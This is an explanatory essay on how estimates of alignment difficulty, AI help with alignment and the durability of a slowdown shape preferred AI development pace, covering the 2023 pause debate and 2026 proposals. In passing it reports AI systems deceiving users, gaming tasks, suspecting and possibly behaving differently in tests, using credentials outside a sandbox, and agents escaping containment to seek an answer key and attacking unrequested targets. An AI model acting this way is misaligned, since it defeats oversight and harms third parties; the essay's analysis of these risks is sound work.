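# How beliefs about alignment difficulty shape the preferred pace of AI development

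## What are people choosing between when they choose a pace for AI?

AI alignment means making an artificial intelligence system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Alignment difficulty is how much work, time, and trial and error it would take to align AI systems far more capable than people. No such systems exist yet, so nobody has measured this difficulty, and the people who study it disagree widely. This matters for policy because their estimates shape how fast they think AI development should go. For example, someone who expects alignment to take another year or two of careful work has little reason to ask for a halt of decades, while someone who expects it to take decades will see little value in a one-year delay.

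Part of the problem is that developers train AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, until the model performs well. No one can then set a particular goal by editing the weights by hand, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Developers instead watch what the model does and try to train away what they dislike, with mixed results. Models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. A developer who catches such a fault today can withdraw the model and try again. The fear is that a later system will be capable enough to hide its faults or resist correction, and that developers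 may not get a second try.

Most of that fear is about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. MIRI's researchers expect human-level AI to lead to it quickly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites as a precedent the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. This suggests that human ability is not a natural stopping point, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve elsewhere, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner and scientific research does not.

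Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. A model that can do an AI researcher's job helps build a better model, which then helps build the next one faster. Scher and colleagues think that once AI can automate AI research, this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years.

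The length of a takeoff matters because safety work takes time. Suppose ten generations of models lie between one that matches a good human researcher and a superintelligence. Before using each generation to build the next, developers need to test it, find where its behaviour differs from what they wanted, repair the training and test again. They have about five weeks per generation if the takeoff lasts one year, and a year per generation if it lasts ten. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote a 2026 proposal for slowing down, drew much the same contrast in Axios' *First look* at the proposal, between "maybe a decade or so" and "just a single year".

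Calendar time is a crude measure, because thousands of AI systems doing research might do more in five weeks than a human team does in a year. But Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that time still matters even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work. At each stage, people or AI systems have to learn how to make the next stage safe before it arrives. If the learning takes longer than the gap between stages, the developers either wait or build a system they do not know how to control.

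Waiting means a slowdown, which is any deliberate reduction in how fast AI capabilities improve. A pause is a slowdown that stops improvement for a time. A company or country's lead is the amount of time it is ahead of its nearest rival. It can slow down alone until that lead runs out, and using the time on safety is called "spending the lead". A longer slowdown requires rivals to slow down too, through an agreement among companies, national regulation or a treaty.

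Developing AI more slowly would give people more time, but it would also delay benefits and could create other problems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and wants the world to be able to slow AI down, lists other drawbacks. International control over AI could concentrate power in few hands. Cautious countries could lose ground to authoritarian ones. Computing power or ideas could pile up unused during a pause and allow AI to advance suddenly when it ends, a problem known as an overhang.

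These trade-offs became a practical matter in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours on the 12th, Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed a slower pace at the frontier (the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them). Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research markedly since the summer, and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

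### How much slower

People who agree that AI development should go slower have made three kinds of proposals for how much slower. The proposals differ mainly in how long they would delay the most dangerous systems and in what would end the delay.

A brief buffer is a delay of weeks to about a year or two, taken close to the point of dangerous capability. Amodei, its most prominent current supporter, writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. He does not call for a specific length of delay, and he does not want training to stop. Altman takes the same position, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026), in which progress would remain rapid but be slower than it could be.

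An adaptive slowdown lasts for years, and its length depends on what researchers learn about safety along the way. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes the course the group recommends, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence to 2040 when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Even with this delay, AI changes society quickly. Rodriguez and Cox note, in their introduction to an interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, that only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s.

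Governments would lift an indefinite halt only once someone had shown that building superintelligence was safe. MIRI favors such a halt, and Scher and colleagues expect the one in their draft treaty to last "potentially decades". Their possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence.

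All three families argue against a fourth position, that AI development should not slow down at all. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argues that a slowdown lets adversaries without the same safety concerns catch up, according to Berkowitz. Zuckerberg's argument depends on companies being able to solve alignment in the ordinary course of business. But someone who thinks alignment is very hard could still accept Sacks's argument if they were convinced that China would not slow down.

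### Three estimates behind the choice

Much of the disagreement between these positions comes from different estimates of three things: how difficult alignment is, how much of the alignment work AI systems can do (AI assistance), and how likely a slowdown is to last as long as intended (durability).

Suppose that human researchers working alone would need thirty years to learn how to align a superintelligence. The work would take three years if AI systems sped it up tenfold, and fifteen if they only doubled its speed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is too short in either case. An agreement with China that held for ten years would be long enough for the three years of work but not the fifteen. Real research would not speed up so evenly, since some of it may wait on experiments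 or human judgement. But the choice of pace still depends on how much AI can speed up alignment research and how long a slowdown can last, as well as on how difficult alignment is.

All three estimates came up in an exchange at the end of November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small", that he believed AI could be built safely, and that stopping or pausing was neither feasible nor desirable. The AI Futures Project replied the next day. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (difficulty). Lifland doubted that the companies' plans to use AI for safety research would cut this to a year or two (assistance). He also argued that the slowdown would probably need an international deal, because the American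 lead over China is far shorter than that slowdown (durability). Lifland read Amodei as thinking that a slowdown within the United States might be enough, but acknowledged that Amodei never says so. Amodei's plan includes coordination with China, but in September he also warned that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead.

Scher and colleagues are even more doubtful about AI assistance. They argue that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the alignment of superintelligence quickly, and that stronger systems that could solve it are more dangerous to build. Either way, people would have to get honest work out of systems they do not yet know how to align. The AI Futures Project accepts part of this worry, so in its scenario AI development stops for years at about the level of the best human experts, while the systems work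 on alignment confined to guarded data centres.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the scenario's writing, argues against taking as long as the work might need. He says the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses, so he wants governments to get what they want from it within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their treaty might fail because of countries outside it or secret projects in member countries, but they would rather design it to last and let leaders end it early.

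The table shows which combination of estimates leads most naturally to which position.

| Position | Alignment difficulty | AI assistance | Durability of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Low: companies fix faults as they appear | Whatever comes in the normal course of business | Low: rivals soon catch up |
| Brief buffer | Moderate: another year or two of focused work could greatly cut the risk | High | Short: about as long as the lead |
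| Adaptive slowdown | High, but uncertain | High, given years with systems held near the level of top human experts | A decade or two, under a deal between the United States and China |
| Indefinite halt | Very high, or too uncertain to bet on | Low, or too risky to rely on | Decades, with worldwide enforcement |

This is a first approximation, and the evidence on each estimate will complicate it. Some people fit their row well. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader wanted a longer delay than the scenario's and guessed that the underlying disagreement was about how hard alignment is. The reader suggested that humanity could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

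Others fit more than one row. Lifland wants an adaptive slowdown but would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. The same beliefs about alignment therefore lead Lifland to three different speeds, depending on what China does.

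Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, and they don't claim to know that alignment will take decades. They argue for preparing a much longer pause because nobody can be confident that five years would be enough, and because even if alignment turned out to be quick, governments would want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

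## What does it mean to call alignment hard, and how far apart are the estimates?

People mean at least four different things when they call alignment hard. One is that developers will probably fail at their current level of effort. Another is that the work will take many years. A third is that the first serious failure would be final, so developers could not learn from it and try again. A fourth is that nobody knows how to tell whether a solution has worked. Each can be true without the others, and each calls for a different response.

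Suppose a company has an AI system as good as its best researchers, and must decide whether to let the system build a more capable successor. If the company is simply spending too little on safety, it can hire more people and run more tests, and a government can require it to do so. In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo compares such costs to the price of seat belts and airbags. A carmaker that spends nothing on safety will make dangerous cars, but it knows what it could buy to make them safer.

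Extra money helps less when each step of the work depends on the one before. If the company needs ten rounds of experiments, and each takes a year and builds on the last, doubling the staff will not finish the work in five years. Kokotajlo expects such delays to add up on the way to superintelligence. Developers may change the basic design of their systems several times, and after some of those changes they may have to stop, reassess and start training again. If alignment is hard in this way, the company should slow down, and it could at least guess for how long.

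If a misaligned successor could permanently take control from people, this company could not learn from that failure as aircraft designers learned from crashes, because nobody would be in a position to correct it. The company would need to practise on systems too weak to do lasting harm. Some researchers do this with "model organisms", real models studied in simplified settings built to bring out misalignment. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, calls them "a testing ground for iteration" in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. But lessons from these weaker models may not apply to a model capable of taking over.

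Finally, the company may have done everything it can think of, and the successor may pass every test. A misaligned system might also pass if it understood its situation and hid its aims until it no longer needed to, which Kokotajlo considers quite plausible. Waiting another five years would help only if someone used the time to find a better way of checking, perhaps by examining what happens inside the model. Because the company lacks a test it can trust, it makes little sense here to fix the length of a slowdown in advance.

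The last two problems are much worse together than apart. A company that could reliably detect misalignment before giving a successor model any power would rarely face a failure it couldn't recover from, and one that could recover from any failure could test its methods by trying them. Much of the case for optimism rests on detection. Under a plan that Anthropic published in 2025, developers audit a model at several points in its training, using many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the rough cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They stop when the model looks well aligned, or when it keeps failing in the same way and they have to rethink the plan. This is a sensible way to deal with faults that an audit finds, but it gives much less protection against a fault that every audit misses.

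### Success as a curve

A single probability of failure mixes these problems together. A more useful estimate for choosing a pace is a curve showing how the chance of aligning superintelligence changes with years of delay at takeoff. In an online discussion between supporters of a global shutdown and supporters of a controlled takeoff like the one in *AI 2040*, a defender of the controlled takeoff wrote that this curve was what mattered. They expected the chance of success to be substantially higher with a delay of years or decades than with no delay. They also mentioned an attempt to survey respected thinkers about their curves. No results seem to have come out by early December 2026, but they would show more directly than any other survey why people want different speeds.

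It is easy to see how such a curve follows from beliefs about difficulty. Someone certain that alignment takes exactly four years of work would draw a line at 0% up to year four and at 100% after it. Someone who thought it equally likely to take one year or twenty would draw a line that jumps to 50% after the first year, stays flat for nineteen years and then jumps to 100%. More generally, let T be the number of years the work requires, which nobody knows, and let *a* be the chance that developers recognise a working solution and use it. The chance of success after a delay of t years is then roughly

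S(t) = *a* × P(T ≤ t).

If there is an 80% chance that ten years is enough to solve alignment, and a 90% chance that developers would recognise and use the solution, a ten-year delay gives a 72% chance of success.

Each of the four kinds of difficulty affects the curve differently. If today's effort is likely to fail, the curve starts low. If the work takes many years, the curve rises late. If developers cannot learn from serious failures, they learn less each year and the curve rises more slowly. If nobody can tell whether a solution has worked, *a* is small, so the curve levels off far below 100% however long the delay lasts.

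The three curves in this table are illustrations with invented numbers.

| Years of delay at takeoff | Quick gains | Steady gains | Late gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 10 | 96% | 80% | 20% |
| 30 | 97% | 90% | 70% |

Someone who believes in quick gains has a strong reason to want one year of delay, because it cuts the chance of failure from 30% to 10%. The next 29 years cut it by only 7 more percentage points. If gains are steady, the first decade of delay cuts the chance of failure by 60 points and the next two decades cut it by 10. If gains come late, the first year cuts it by 1 point, and the last 20 of the 30 years cut it by 50.

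The choice of pace therefore depends on how steeply the curve rises, and where, rather than on how high it starts. Somebody who thought the chance of success was 50% whatever anyone did would be very worried but would have no reason to delay for the sake of alignment, though they might prefer that nobody build superintelligence at all.

The curves also leave out how much research can be done in a year, which depends on computing power and on the models available to experiment on. Two people who agree about the underlying problem may therefore draw different curves because they assume different amounts of research per year.

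### Earlier scales of difficulty

In 2023 Anthropic set out three scenarios for how hard alignment might be. In the optimistic one, the alignment methods of the time were already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, advanced AI could plausibly lead to catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, alignment was essentially unsolvable and the right course was not to build very advanced AI. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, then drew the possibilities as probability distributions over a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme among the points in between.

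It is hard to place an unsolved problem on a scale like Olah's. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to do so by first working out how hard each of Olah's comparison projects was. It then estimates how much work has gone into alignment so far, and how far the other projects had got after a similar amount. The essay rightly treats "So will we be done in time?" as a further question, because even a moderately hard problem can be impossible to finish by a deadline. The answer to that question depends on when very capable AI arrives.

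Sammy Martin's scale, also from 2023, has ten levels. At the bottom, AI systems are aligned more or less by default. Slightly higher up, training on human feedback is enough. The upper levels require methods that don't exist yet, and at the top no method works. A follow-up a year later, *How difficult is AI alignment*, found no consensus on which level is correct. It also noted that the most worrying failures, such as a model that deceives its developers about its aims, had not yet been seen outside experiments.

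Martin's levels describe which methods would be enough, but not how long it would take to get them to work. An advanced method might take a few months if AI systems helped develop it, and a simple one might need ten years of testing before anyone could trust it with a superintelligence. Two people who agree on the level can therefore want slowdowns of very different lengths.

### What prominent researchers and executives expect

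Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, gave some of the most specific recent estimates in a November 2026 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and at significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up Christiano's message as a 50% chance of disaster if the world goes as fast as it can.

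All of these numbers reflect more than alignment difficulty. The risk of takeover within a year also depends on how soon superintelligence arrives and how careful its developers are. Someone who thought alignment was impossible but superintelligence was twenty years away would put next year's risk near zero.

Another of Christiano's judgements comes closer. According to Patel's summary, he thinks that fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The overall odds could still be better than even. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed for unrelated reasons, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. If they all failed for the same reason, for example because a capable enough model could fool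 each of them, the chance would stay at 40%. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a better solution during the intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo has estimated the risk at two paces of development. He told 80,000 Hours that loss of control is more likely than not at the current racing pace. If governments followed the plan in *AI 2040* and delayed superintelligence by about a decade, he would still expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He does not think a few months would be enough to solve alignment, and he doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research.

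The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* considers an intermediate case, in which a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months and is willing to slow down for several of them. *Distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap* reports that the roadmap's two contributors consider a misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" even then. Together, these statements most resemble the curve with steady gains. The comparison is rough because the plan in *AI 2040* would also make AI research public and change who controls the technology, and because some of the remaining 15% may come from dangers other than misalignment.

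Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat AI development as having a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He would stop if he believed that nobody could build AI safely. He claims that the right choices can make the risk very small, but he could believe this and still expect many developers to choose badly. His main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about what happens when people do choose well. Kokotajlo still sees a one in seven chance of catastrophe after a decade of caution, whereas Amodei expects an extra year or two to make a great difference.

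MIRI's researchers are at the other end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their co-authors wrote in 2025 that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This claim is again conditional, and Bensinger and colleagues do not claim that alignment is impossible. In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at the UK AI Security Institute who is now chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution. Yudkowsky said that neither today's institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence, and gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records that Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, the curve stays almost flat until the institutions change, and a few more years of the present kind of work would help very little.

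The most optimistic well-known estimate comes from a 2023 essay, *AI Is Easy to Control*, in which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers can inspect and adjust everything inside an AI system and rerun it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person. More recent optimists tend to be less confident. David Dalrymple, who has found models better aligned than expected, still puts the low end of existential risk at 5%, according to Transformer, and considers the hardest part untested.

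Even one person's figures can vary widely with the question. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10% a reasonable number for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years. They also quote him as saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50%.

Surveys confirm that estimates vary widely but do little to explain why. In February 2026, 59 people who lead or influence work on AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine of the 59 said 70% or more. They had already decided that the danger deserved their attention, so their median is probably higher than that of AI researchers in general. The question also covered every cause of disaster, not only misaligned AI. In a much larger survey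 of AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not a leading answer when a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. This does not necessarily contradict the surveys above, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may well first name misinformation or job losses, which are already happening.

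Support for a slower pace is also a poor measure of how hard people think alignment is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In an older survey, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, about two-thirds of alignment researchers did. Either figure could include both people who wanted six more months of testing and people who wanted a thirty-year halt.

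### How well aligned are the models of 2026?

Better evidence about existing models has so far narrowed these differences less than one would hope, partly because a person can think well of today's models and still fear later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who posts online as evhub, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between the values that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would reach on full reflection and those of a median human, he would probably choose Claude's. Yet he remained very worried about the alignment of future systems.

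Some test results from 2026 are encouraging. Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for testing). The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). An optimist can point out that Anthropic found a serious fault and made it less than a tenth as frequent within one generation of models. One would expect this kind of progress if developers can solve alignment in the ordinary course of their work.

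The improvement is hard to check because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may behave well because it has better aims, or because it thinks somebody is watching. The finding does not show that the improvement is false, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it. If the same share held in a test of 1,000 runs, only 40 would show no sign of suspicion. Those would be enough to notice a return to the 39% of Mythos 5, which would mean about sixteen bad runs, but far too few to tell a rate of 3% from one of 1%. A model might also suspect a test without showing it.

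OpenAI's experience in 2026 allows the same two readings. The company scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. To someone who trusts detection, this is a success, since the tests caught the fault and the company acted on it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, responded, "I think it's about time". A pessimist would add that a leading developer had been preparing to release a deceptive model, and that tests can't stop a misaligned model that passes them.

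The most serious case happened outside the laboratory, in mid-2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to 80,000 Hours, a model had used previously unknown software flaws to escape its test and was searching Hugging Face's systems for an answer key. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response.

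In the July interview, Luisa Rodriguez raised the optimistic reading with Kokotajlo, that OpenAI would learn from the Hugging Face incident and make a repeat much less likely. She asked why developers couldn't keep fixing each failure as it came. Kokotajlo answered that this works only for failures people can see, not for those a misaligned system hides. The incident cannot settle which view is right about later systems, because the agents were trying to get an answer key and OpenAI was still able to stop when people found out what had happened.

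## How did the 2023 pause debate divide people?

People were already arguing about how long to slow AI down in 2023, when they had seen far less misbehaviour from models. The argument became public when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute asked all AI companies to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's new model and the most capable one in public use. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter came out at the end of March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

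The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent auditors would then check. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the companies refused. They did not say how anyone would verify it, as Fortune pointed out, or why six months would be long enough. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so a person could sign without any view on how hard alignment was.

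Yudkowsky's view of alignment's difficulty led him not to sign the letter. Writing in TIME on 29 March, he called a six-month moratorium better than nothing but far too little. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, about half the time between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the abilities of 2023. He also expected no second try, because a failure would kill everyone. OpenAI planned to have a future AI system do the alignment work, and he thought just hearing this plan should make any sensible person panic.

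Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. To enforce the ban, they would have to be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that refused to join, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He added two days later that he did not expect governments to do any of this.

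### The debate week and its five positions

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Effective altruism is a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The main posts appeared between 16 and 25 September, and Scott Alexander summarised them in October in *Pause For Thought* (2023).

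The participants broadly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above some limit, such as the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4, and leave smaller models alone or regulate them lightly. They would enforce the ban at home by tracking advanced chips, and abroad by refusing to export chips to countries that didn't join. The participants disagreed about whether a pause could work, whether it would help, and when it should start and end. Alexander sorted their answers into five categories: a simple pause, a surgical pause, a regulatory pause, a total stop and no pause.

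A simple pause is a break of fixed length, like the six months proposed in the open letter. No participant defended it, although many had signed the letter. Alexander called the letter a compromise that people had signed to show support for one of the stronger positions behind it. The objections were practical. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not stop anything. If it did, chips would keep improving in the meantime and create an overhang. The most careful companies were also the most likely to obey, which would let the others catch up.

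Not everyone thought a six-month pause would do harm. Much like Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought a voluntary, temporary pause was obviously a good idea but did not go far enough.

A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency that can examine new frontier models, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration examines drugs. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen each proposed a version. Alexander expected such an agency to block too much. His example was American nuclear power, where strict regulators had prevented major accidents partly by blocking almost all new plants. Someone who fears extinction might gladly accept that outcome for AI, but only if the agency's tests can catch a dangerous system. The agency offers much less protection if a misaligned model can fool the examiners or do serious harm during testing.

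People with that fear tended to want a total stop, in which nobody trains frontier models. Alexander found it hard to imagine one that worked for more than a few years, though he conceded it might gain a few decades. Countries outside the agreement could keep training models on their own chips. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until somebody could train a dangerous model on a laptop, and governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers too.

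Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, opposed a pause. She thought alignment research was going well and that a pause would interrupt it. She also expected a realistic pause to cover only some countries. The least cautious researchers would then move abroad, while companies at home would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. She predicted that as countries outside the pause caught up, political pressure would build to end it quickly, and AI would then advance rapidly.

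### The surgical pause

Supporters of a surgical pause wanted to stop AI development when stopping would be most useful, and for as long as possible. They believed that alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so they wanted to start the pause just before someone could build dangerous AI. They also wanted to end it before a less careful rival caught up, so it could last no longer than the lead over that rival.

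Alexander imagined that the West was about to build dangerous AI and that China was two years behind. The right pause would then last 1.9999 years, less than an hour short of China's lag. For example, if the West were on track to build it in January 2030 and China in January 2032, a six-month pause in 2023 would delay the West until July 2030 and cut its lead to eighteen months. Researchers would have spent that pause studying GPT-4. If the West instead waited until January 2030 to pause, it could stop for almost two years, study much stronger models, and still finish first.

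The precision is meant as a joke, since nobody knows a lead to the hour. If China were one year behind and the West stopped for nearly two, China would finish about a year before the West. If the West misjudged when it would be able to build the dangerous system, it might build it before stopping. Supporters therefore advised caution about both estimates, which in practice means stopping sooner, and for less time, than one's best guess suggests.

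*How to think about slowing AI* (2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts, argued that the value of a slowdown depends on its timing. He thought it would be "great" if the leading companies agreed to slow down during "crunch time", the period shortly before critical systems arrive. Critical systems are, roughly, those that would cause an existential catastrophe if they were misaligned. He thought the same agreement would be "bad" in 2023, because the companies would use up their lead and have less power to slow down later. He also opposed an immediate moratorium in the United States but favoured a strong global treaty.

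Stein-Perlman expected that people could see crunch time coming about a year ahead by watching for nearly dangerous abilities. One doubtful commenter asked what the signs would be and whether anyone had written them down, and another thought crunch time had already begun.

A large political advantage of a surgical pause is that the leading company could do it alone, without a treaty or a law, because it would be using up its own lead. But the length of the pause depends on how far behind the rival is, not on how much alignment work remains. A two-year pause would be four times as long as necessary if the work takes six months, and would cover a fifth of the work if it takes ten years. Someone can support the plan without knowing how long the work will take, but the plan is most valuable if the chance of success rises steeply in the first year or two of delay.

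### What the contributors wanted and why

The table gives the position of each main contributor and the belief that did most to support it.

| Contributor | Preferred course | Main belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Nora Belrose, EleutherAI | No pause | Difficulty: developers could already align models like GPT-4 well, and learned most by working with stronger ones |
| Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI | No indefinite pause; unsure about a brief one; open to licensing | Durability: a pause might never end, and keeping it up for decades could take a global police state |
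| Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts | A slowdown close to dangerous capability, or a strong global treaty | Durability: a lead spent early is not there when time matters most |
| Anonymous researcher at a major AI company | A pause when tests find dangerous abilities | Durability: people would accept a longer pause once they had clear evidence of danger |
| David Manheim, ALTER | An international regulator with the power to ban dangerous models | Durability: nobody could yet enforce an immediate pause, but governments could build the means to |
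| Holly Elmore, pause campaigner | A worldwide pause until it is safe to proceed, won by public pressure | Difficulty: alignment might never work, so companies should have to prove their systems safe |
| Rob Bensinger, MIRI | A worldwide pause of several decades | Difficulty: so great that it hardly mattered which company built superintelligence first |

The anonymous researcher proposed a conditional pause, which resembles the surgical pause but has a trigger that anyone can check. For example, developers might have to stop once a model could do, with 80% reliability, 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own. They could continue only after showing that the danger would not arise. The researcher thought such a rule would win far wider support than an immediate ban, partly because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing.

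None of these positions rested mainly on the belief that AI could help with alignment. Belrose came closest, since she expected progress to be gradual enough for developers to use well-tested AI systems from one generation to help align the next.

### Where beliefs about difficulty predict the position

Beliefs about alignment difficulty explain the two ends of the table well. Belrose thought alignment was going well and wanted no pause, while Bensinger thought humanity was nowhere near ready and wanted a pause of decades. Bensinger's pessimism also removed a common argument against pausing, that it would let careless companies catch up with careful ones. This matters little if both would lose control of superintelligence.

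A commenter replying to Bensinger used numbers to show how much beliefs about alignment difficulty matter. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away. After a two-year pause, progress might be faster, so that dangerous AI arrives eighteen months after the pause ends. The pause then gains six months overall but makes the last stage more hurried. Someone who gives researchers a 50% chance of solving alignment in three steady years, but only 10% on the interrupted schedule, should oppose the pause. Someone almost certain that researchers will fail either way loses very little from the pause and gains six months. Bensinger wanted the extra months to give governments time to step in.

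After the debate, Manheim thought that most of the differences were about predictions rather than values. In his account, quoted in *Pause For Thought*, those optimistic about alignment opposed pausing, and most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. This is one participant's impression of a small, self-selected group, but it supports the idea that people would agree more about pace if they agreed more about alignment.

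The rule works much less well for people in the middle. The anonymous researcher wrote that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment would not change their view of pausing, because that view depended on how much a pause would improve the odds. They tentatively thought a permanent worldwide ban might be the best outcome, and set it aside only because they considered it unrealistic. If they had thought a ban could be enforced, their position might have been close to Bensinger's.

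Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took a similar view a month after the debate. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, but was unsure whether a partial pause would help. His fear of advanced AI was consistent with a halt, but his doubts about who would join led him to promote a weaker option, responsible scaling policies, which are company rules that tie further development to safety measures. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

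Manheim and Belrose also disagreed about treaties, for reasons that had little to do with alignment. Belrose thought that most treaties of this kind fail, and that one strict enough to succeed would require something like global tyranny. Manheim thought that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and pointed to the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But after a commenter, Gerald Monroe, argued that several countries had built nuclear weapons despite the danger, Manheim accepted that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had claimed.

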